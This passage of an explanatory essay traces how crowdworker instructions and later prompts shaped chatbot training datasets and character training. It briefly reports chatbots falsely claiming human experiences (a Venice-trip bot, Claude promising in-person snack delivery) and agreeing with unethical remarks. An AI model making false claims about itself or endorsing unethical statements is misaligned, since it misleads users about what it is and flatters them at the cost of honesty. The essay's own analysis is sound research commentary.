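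Newer models still have trouble with this. *NormGenesis* (2025) includes a generated Korean scene in which a man who arrives late apologizes to his friends politely, then continues in casual speech. According to research cited in *LoCar* (2026), honorifics are one reason language models struggle to understand Korean dialogue. The Korean project with the sloth told participants to be polite whatever level of formality they used. Mainly to protect privacy, it also told them not to ask who the other person was, which is nearly the opposite of PersonaChat's request to get to know each other.

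To build a Japanese counterpart to BlenderBot, Sugiyama and colleagues had Japanese workers write new personas and 5,000 new chats instead of translating the English ones. For their version of EmpatheticDialogues, they translated only the 32 emotion words and, to save money, had one worker write both sides of each conversation. They considered translating Wizard of Wikipedia but gave up because many of its topics rarely come up in Japanese conversation. Writing a new version had not worked either, because the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article mostly defines its subject and gave the worker playing the wizard too little to talk about.

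The researchers couldn't build BlendedSkillTalk without a knowledge dataset, so they made a different dataset. Eighty people talked about their own favorite things, each with more than 60 of the others. Then 32 crowdworkers chatted with models trained on each dataset and rated them from 0 to 10 on 13 questions.

| Training data | Average rating | Attentiveness | Average rating with extra information |
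|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese PersonaChat | 4.91 | 5.34 | 3.38 |
| Japanese EmpatheticDialogues | 5.06 | 4.31 | 3.20 |
| Favorite things | 6.27 | 8.12 | 6.30 |

The first model was given a persona as extra information, and the second an emotion and a situation. Both models kept returning to this information, and their ratings fell sharply. The third had only a number identifying the speaker. PersonaChat did not even give users a stronger sense of the chatbot's personality than the other datasets.

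Length may explain much of the advantage of the conversations about favorite things, in which people spoke as themselves. These conversations averaged 35 messages, compared with about 12 in the Japanese PersonaChat, and the test conversations ran to 30. Having people speak as themselves also did not stop chatbots from talking as if they were human. The chatbot that talked about Venice was trained on these conversations, and it made false claims about itself by repeating the pattern of people's true statements about their travels.

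Other developers have collected conversations directly in their own languages. Chen and colleagues list a Chinese dataset similar to PersonaChat, and Chinese and Korean counterparts of Multi-Session Chat. Translation remains attractive because it is cheap and gives every language the same content, but *Multi3WOZ* (2023) warns that in task-oriented dialogue it produces unnatural conversation and misleadingly high test scores. *Open-Source Large Language Models as Multilingual Crowdworkers* (2025) reports that a language model gave XPersona low marks for how specific and humane its conversations were. However, the comparison was with the paper's own dataset, and some of the vagueness may have been in the English original.

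Another approach is to keep the English personas and change the parts that look foreign. Han and Heo (2025), in *Not All Personas Are Worth It*, used a language model to review 200,000 machine-written personas and rewrite the 114,122 it classified as unsuitable for South Korea. An admirer of the British film director Danny Boyle became an admirer of Bong Joon-ho, and a retired coal miner became a retired factory worker, although South Korea has had coal mines too. The same type of model rated the new personas 4.55 out of 5 for fitting Korean culture, up from 3.05. That is weak evidence, since the ratings reflect the model's own picture of Korea, and many of the changes only replaced a name or place.

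Changing a persona's labels can do harm in areas where the details matter more, such as mental health. *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets* (2026) changed the nationality and language in English-based personas of people with different levels of depression. Models judging the resulting conversations identified the intended severity well in English but less accurately in Bengali and Hindi. The problem was worst when smaller models wrote the conversations.

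Recent Japanese work on empathy uses both translated and newly written material. *I Understand How You Feel* (2026) combines the Japanese EmpatheticDialogues with a machine translation of ESConv, the emotional support dataset, and had three bilingual annotators check the translations, including for cultural appropriateness. For *EmplifAI*, Japanese workers wrote about their own medical experiences, but they had to start from one of 28 emotions translated from an English list. Two native speakers had reviewed the translations.

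## Does replacing crowdworkers with language models remove the effect of instructions?

No, because when a language model writes the personas, or both sides of a conversation, the developer's prompt takes the place of the worker's instructions. The model also has tendencies, some of them learned from the human conversations it is supposed to replace.

### Bots that imitate three groups of workers

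*BotsTalk* stays closest to crowdsourcing. It trained one bot each on ConvAI2, Wizard of Wikipedia and EmpatheticDialogues, then had the three bots write blended conversations like those in BlendedSkillTalk.

1. The program takes two consecutive messages from one of the crowdsourced datasets and looks up personas, a topic and an emotional situation with similar wording.
2. Each bot proposes the next message. It sees only the information for its own skill, so the empathetic bot might mention its torn sandals while playing someone who wears sneakers every day.
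3. A moderator program, which sees all the information, rejects any proposal that contradicts it. About half of the proposals failed this check.
4. The bot currently in charge picks the best remaining proposal. If it comes from another bot, that bot takes over, unless the moderator finds the change of skill too abrupt.
5. The conversation stops after exactly ten messages.

This produced 300,000 conversations. Judges found them more engaging than BlendedSkillTalk's by 57% to 43%, more human by 56% to 44% and more interesting by 53% to 47%. The judges saw only 100 conversations from each dataset, so all three leads could be due to chance.

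The bots got nearly everything from the crowdworkers, including the opening messages. A retrieval model trained on the bots' conversations scored within about two percentage points of the specialist model on each of the three original datasets. One trained on BlendedSkillTalk scored 9 to 15 points below the specialists. BlendedSkillTalk's much smaller size explains some of the difference, but the bots had also learned to write from the same three datasets.

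Because the conversations had a fixed length, bots that finished early kept wishing each other a good weekend, whereas PersonaChat's workers had stopped without saying goodbye. The moderator also didn't check whether messages made sense, and in one printed conversation a bot remarks that Air Jordans "are good for calves".

### Everyday facts turned into conversations

*SODA* (Kim, Hessel and colleagues, 2022) used the language model GPT-3.5 instead of crowdworkers to write conversations. Each began with a fact from a large database about social life. One such fact was that someone must take a step toward a goal before getting closer to it. A template turned this into two sentences about a woman called Madeleine. GPT-3.5 expanded them into a short story, named her coach as the other speaker, and wrote their conversation.

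Filters cut 2.2 million conversations to 1,486,896. They removed conversations that were too short or too long, had more than two speakers, contained dangerous material or no longer contained the original fact. They also removed the 5.6% in which a speaker wasn't human, such as a dog or a broomstick. This time, a filter is the reason a chatbot trained on the remaining conversations has only human speakers to copy.

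Judges compared 300 SODA conversations with 300 from BlendedSkillTalk and 300 from DailyDialog. They preferred SODA's on every measure, including natural flow, except how much each reply depended on earlier ones, where SODA and BlendedSkillTalk did about equally well. A chatbot trained mainly on SODA also beat BlenderBot by 64% to 36% at continuing BlendedSkillTalk conversations, although only BlenderBot had trained on that dataset.

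SODA took no dialogue from PersonaChat or its successors, so any patterns in its conversations must come from the facts, the prompt, the filters or GPT-3.5. In samples of the more emotional conversations, approval was more common than disapproval in both SODA and the crowdworker-written BlendedSkillTalk. An automatic classifier found approval in 10.2% of SODA's messages and disapproval in 2.7%, compared with 4.2% and 1.4% in BlendedSkillTalk. Kim and colleagues added the ProsocialDialog dataset to their chatbot's training because chatbots often agree with unethical remarks.

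### PersonaChat, continued by a model

In *Faithful Persona-based Conversational Dataset Generation with Large Language Models*, Jandaghi, Sheng and colleagues (2023) started from PersonaChat to build Synthetic-Persona-Chat, a dataset of 20,000 conversations.

The researchers grouped PersonaChat's persona sentences by subject and asked a language model what question each group answered, such as "What is your job?" The model then invented and answered further questions, such as ones about hair color or talents. This raised the number of persona sentences from 4,723 to 10,371. A program combined them into characters with five sentences each, checked for contradictions, and paired characters who had several subjects in common. The researchers expected such pairs to have more engaging conversations.

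The prompt for writing a conversation contained five sample conversations with their personas and a request for more like them. The model wrote several candidates. The same model then removed those that were toxic or contradicted a persona, and chose the best of the rest for qualities such as depth and likability. The chosen conversations joined the pool of samples for the next round, so after three rounds the model was partly imitating conversations it had written and selected itself.

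To test the result, the researchers showed people a synthetic conversation and a PersonaChat conversation between the same two characters, and asked which, if either, a computer had written. People picked only the synthetic one in 17.2% of cases in the first round and 8.8% in the third. But in the third round, they thought a computer had written only the human one 35% of the time. The results may therefore depend as much on PersonaChat as on the model, since two strangers reciting their profiles can easily sound artificial. The third round also had only 11 judges, who didn't agree with each other very well.

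The model followed some parts of its prompts better than others. The prompts prohibited conversations that were "direct copies of their profiles", and PersonaChat's workers were likewise not supposed to copy their personas. A program that picks replies by matching words can measure how well each group complied. Giving this program the personas raised its score from 18.7% to 36.9% on PersonaChat but only from 19.9% to 26.2% on the synthetic conversations, so the model reused fewer persona words than the workers had.

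The models followed instructions about length less closely. The prompt specified fewer than eight turns, but the conversations average 11.8 turns per speaker. The prompt for new persona sentences called for "only one short sentence", but the results were about twice as long as the workers' sentences. For SODA, GPT-3.5 was prompted for a "long in-depth conversation" but wrote an average of only 7.6 messages, about half as many as in PersonaChat.

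The paper's sample conversation is also very agreeable. One character is unsociable and has a weakness for sweets. The other is a Russian business student who likes rock music, travel and skiing. In seven of the 23 messages, one character uses "too" to say that they share the other's tastes or are free on the same weekend. By the end, the unsociable character has arranged to go skiing with the student, a stranger, and neither has mentioned sweets. The two personas have little in common, so the rule for pairing characters doesn't explain this agreeableness. This is only one conversation, but research on much larger numbers of machine-written personas has found the same pleasantness.

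### Personas that are too pleasant

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, measured what happens as a model writes more of a persona. They generated about a million American personas with six language models, in four versions:

- only age, sex, race and state, drawn from census data without a language model;
- the same, with details such as income and occupation that a model chose from fixed categories;
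- the same, with open-ended details such as politics and leisure; or
- a free description based on the census details.

They then asked language models to answer questions as these people would. In simulated presidential elections, the personas with only census details came closest to the real results. The more detail a model had added to the personas, the further left the vote moved. In one simulation of the 2024 election that used the most freely written descriptions, every state voted Democratic. The personas also came to prefer *La La Land* to *Transformers* and the humanities to science and engineering.

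The likely reason is that the descriptions grew more positive as they grew longer. Words such as "love", "proud" and "community" were common, and hardship was rare. PersonaChat's workers often wrote about pets and hobbies, but they also invented a husband whose wife no longer likes him, a McDonald's employee whose parents did not want him, and someone who is "a closet cannibal". These examples are hand-picked, and nobody seems to have compared the two sets of personas systematically.

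The researchers had told the models to write "unbiased" personas. They also tried several wordings that urged neutrality when the models simulated people's answers, but these made no substantial difference, so a developer can't count on an instruction to remove a model's tendency. Most of the models leaned the same way, although Yi-34B leaned strongly to the right.

Synthetic personas are now available in very large numbers. PersonaHub, released in 2024, has a billion, which *Polypersona* (2025) describes as drawn from web data. *MatrAIx* (2026) reports 8.3 billion records, roughly one for every person alive. But a large set isn't necessarily varied, and many projects never specify whom their personas should represent. *Whose Personae?* (2025), a review of persona experiments, found that 43% of the papers targeted an undifferentiated "general population".

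One remedy is to start from official statistics. NVIDIA does this for its Nemotron-Personas collections, which cover ten regions. According to *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), it has used the American collection in general chat and safety training. But matching each statistic separately is not enough. Suppose half of a country's adults are women and 2% are welders. A collection could match both figures and still make half of its welders women, even if most of the country's welders are men. *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity* (2026) therefore audits whether NVIDIA's Korean collection combines traits realistically. Such combinations matter in South Korea, where men and women often do different jobs and men must serve in the military.

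Designers also have to choose what the descriptions should be about, because official statistics don't settle that. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) lists seven descriptions in each Korean record: professional, sports, arts, travel, culinary, family and a summary. Apart from travel, these subjects also appear in PersonaChat's example persona, the vegetarian whose father worked for Ford. There is no sign that NVIDIA copied PersonaChat. A crowdworker could have ignored the example and written about debt or a feud with a neighbor, but a fixed list of headings gives every record the same subjects.

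### A character made from written principles

Developers also use language models to shape an AI assistant's character. Willison (2024) quotes Anthropic's description of how it did this for its assistant, Claude. Claude wrote messages that a user might send about a given trait, such as questions about Claude's values. Given the list of desired traits, it then wrote several replies to each message and ranked them by how well they fitted the traits. Anthropic used the rankings to train a reward model, and used that model to teach Claude the traits.

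An account quoted in RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes this as "without any human data". That is true of the messages, replies and rankings, but people still chose and worded the traits. Anthropic says it favored broad traits over narrow opinions where possible, which is itself an important instruction. In January 2026 it published a much fuller document, *Claude's Constitution*, describing the values and behavior it intends Claude to have.

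Outsiders can't see exactly how Anthropic trains Claude, but Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues published a complete method of their own in *Open Character Training* (2025). They wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters. One statement for the humorous character begins, "I am comfortable acknowledging my own imperfections humorously". Each list looks much like a PersonaChat persona, except that it describes a temperament instead of a job and a pet. More importantly, the model doesn't need the list during a conversation, because training has already built the character into it.

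A larger "teacher" model answered a set of prompts while playing the character, and the model in training answered the same prompts normally. For each prompt $x$, let $y^+$ be the teacher's answer and $y^-$ the ordinary one. The main part of the training makes this quantity smaller:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y^+ \mid x)}{p_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{p(y^- \mid x)}{p_0(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

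$p$ is the probability that the model now gives an answer, $p_0$ is the probability it gave before training, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.1. At the start of training, both fractions are 1 and the quantity is 0.69. If the teacher's answer becomes ten times as likely and the ordinary one a tenth as likely, the quantity falls to 0.49. Unlike BlenderBot's fine-tuning, which only gave it replies to copy, this method also gives the model an answer to move away from, so a developer could in principle use it to discourage easy agreement or a stock phrase.

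The model then wrote 12,000 texts in character, 10,000 about itself and 2,000 conversations with itself, and was trained on them. A Llama model with a nonchalant character wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". It also listed "eight guiding principles", which mostly restated the list its developers had written.

Models also have tendencies before anyone gives them written principles. In a discussion of why assistants seem human, Anthropic argues that human-like behavior is largely a default that developers don't have to add. Claude once told employees that it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a blazer and tie. The network trained on film subtitles in 2015 had likewise claimed to have human jobs, though no one had instructed it to.

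### What took the place of each kind of instruction?

| PersonaChat | Machine-written conversations | Character training |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to get to know each other | Request for a "long in-depth conversation" | List of principles |
| Example persona of a vegetarian | Five sample conversations in the prompt | The teacher's answers |
| Software limit of 15 words per message | BotsTalk's ten messages; SODA's limit of 4 to 20 | No close equivalent |
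| Bonus for good conversations | A critic that keeps the best candidate | Ranking of replies |

The distinction between an instruction and an enforced rule is as useful for language models as it was for crowdworkers. Prompts about length often failed, while the software in BotsTalk stopped every conversation at ten messages, whether or not that suited the conversation. The preference for brevity has also survived. PersonaChat's designers wanted short persona sentences, and *Using AI for User Representation* (2025), an analysis of 83 prompts for generating personas, found that researchers often try to keep the model's descriptions concise.

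### Easier to test, but possibly more uniform

The main advantage of a prompt is that a developer can change one sentence and run it again. Kim and colleagues estimated that a SODA conversation cost about two cents in 2022. At that price, generating as many conversations as PersonaChat contains would cost about $220, and a second version with different instructions would cost another $220.

The SODA paper reports a small experiment on this question. GPT-3.5 wrote 100 conversations from a prompt that asked only for a long, in-depth conversation between two people, with no story to base it on. Judges found these less specific and less interesting than SODA's conversations, though about equally natural. The comparison is imperfect because SODA's conversations had been through more filters. Still, it suggests that a model told just to chat writes conversations with as little content as crowdworkers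 do.

Li and colleagues compared four kinds of persona, and Maiya and colleagues compared 11 characters. These are also controlled comparisons, and running them at the same scale with people would be very expensive. A developer could also generate personas with and without the vegetarian example and count how many mention a parent's job. That would show how the example affects a model, but not how it affected the workers of 2018.

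The main worry is that synthetic conversations will be too uniform. PersonaChat's workers read the same instructions but had different lives, tastes and levels of patience, whereas a single model can repeat the same habits throughout a dataset. The direct evidence for this is limited. Jandaghi and colleagues sorted conversations between similar characters into a tree of topics and found 27 broad topics in both PersonaChat and the synthetic version. At the third level, which had the most topics, PersonaChat had 470 and the synthetic version had 403. That is a modest loss, and the model had five human or earlier synthetic conversations to imitate each time.

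SODA scores higher for vocabulary variety (68.0) than PersonaChat (43.6) and BlendedSkillTalk (64.2), which seems to be evidence for the opposite view, but the score is an average of the variety within each conversation and doesn't measure repetition between them. A model that wrote the same conversation 1.5 million times would score just as well if that conversation had a varied vocabulary. SODA's conversations start from different facts, which makes this impossible in practice and probably protects against repetition better than asking the model to be varied.

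Character training shows how similar different models can become when they are trained with one set of instructions. Maiya and colleagues tested which of about 150 traits each of three models tended to adopt when given a choice of two. The average correlation between the models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the same characters. The method was meant to have this effect, and the shared teacher may have contributed as much as the written principles. The teacher also judged which trait each reply showed. But if a list of principles has an unintended side effect, models from different companies could all acquire it.

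Using several models to write a dataset may therefore help less than hiring several hundred people, though this is a conjecture. None of these studies ran a fair test, which would give the same instructions to a few hundred workers, to one model and to a mixture of models, then count how often the most common phrases and subjects appear in each collection.
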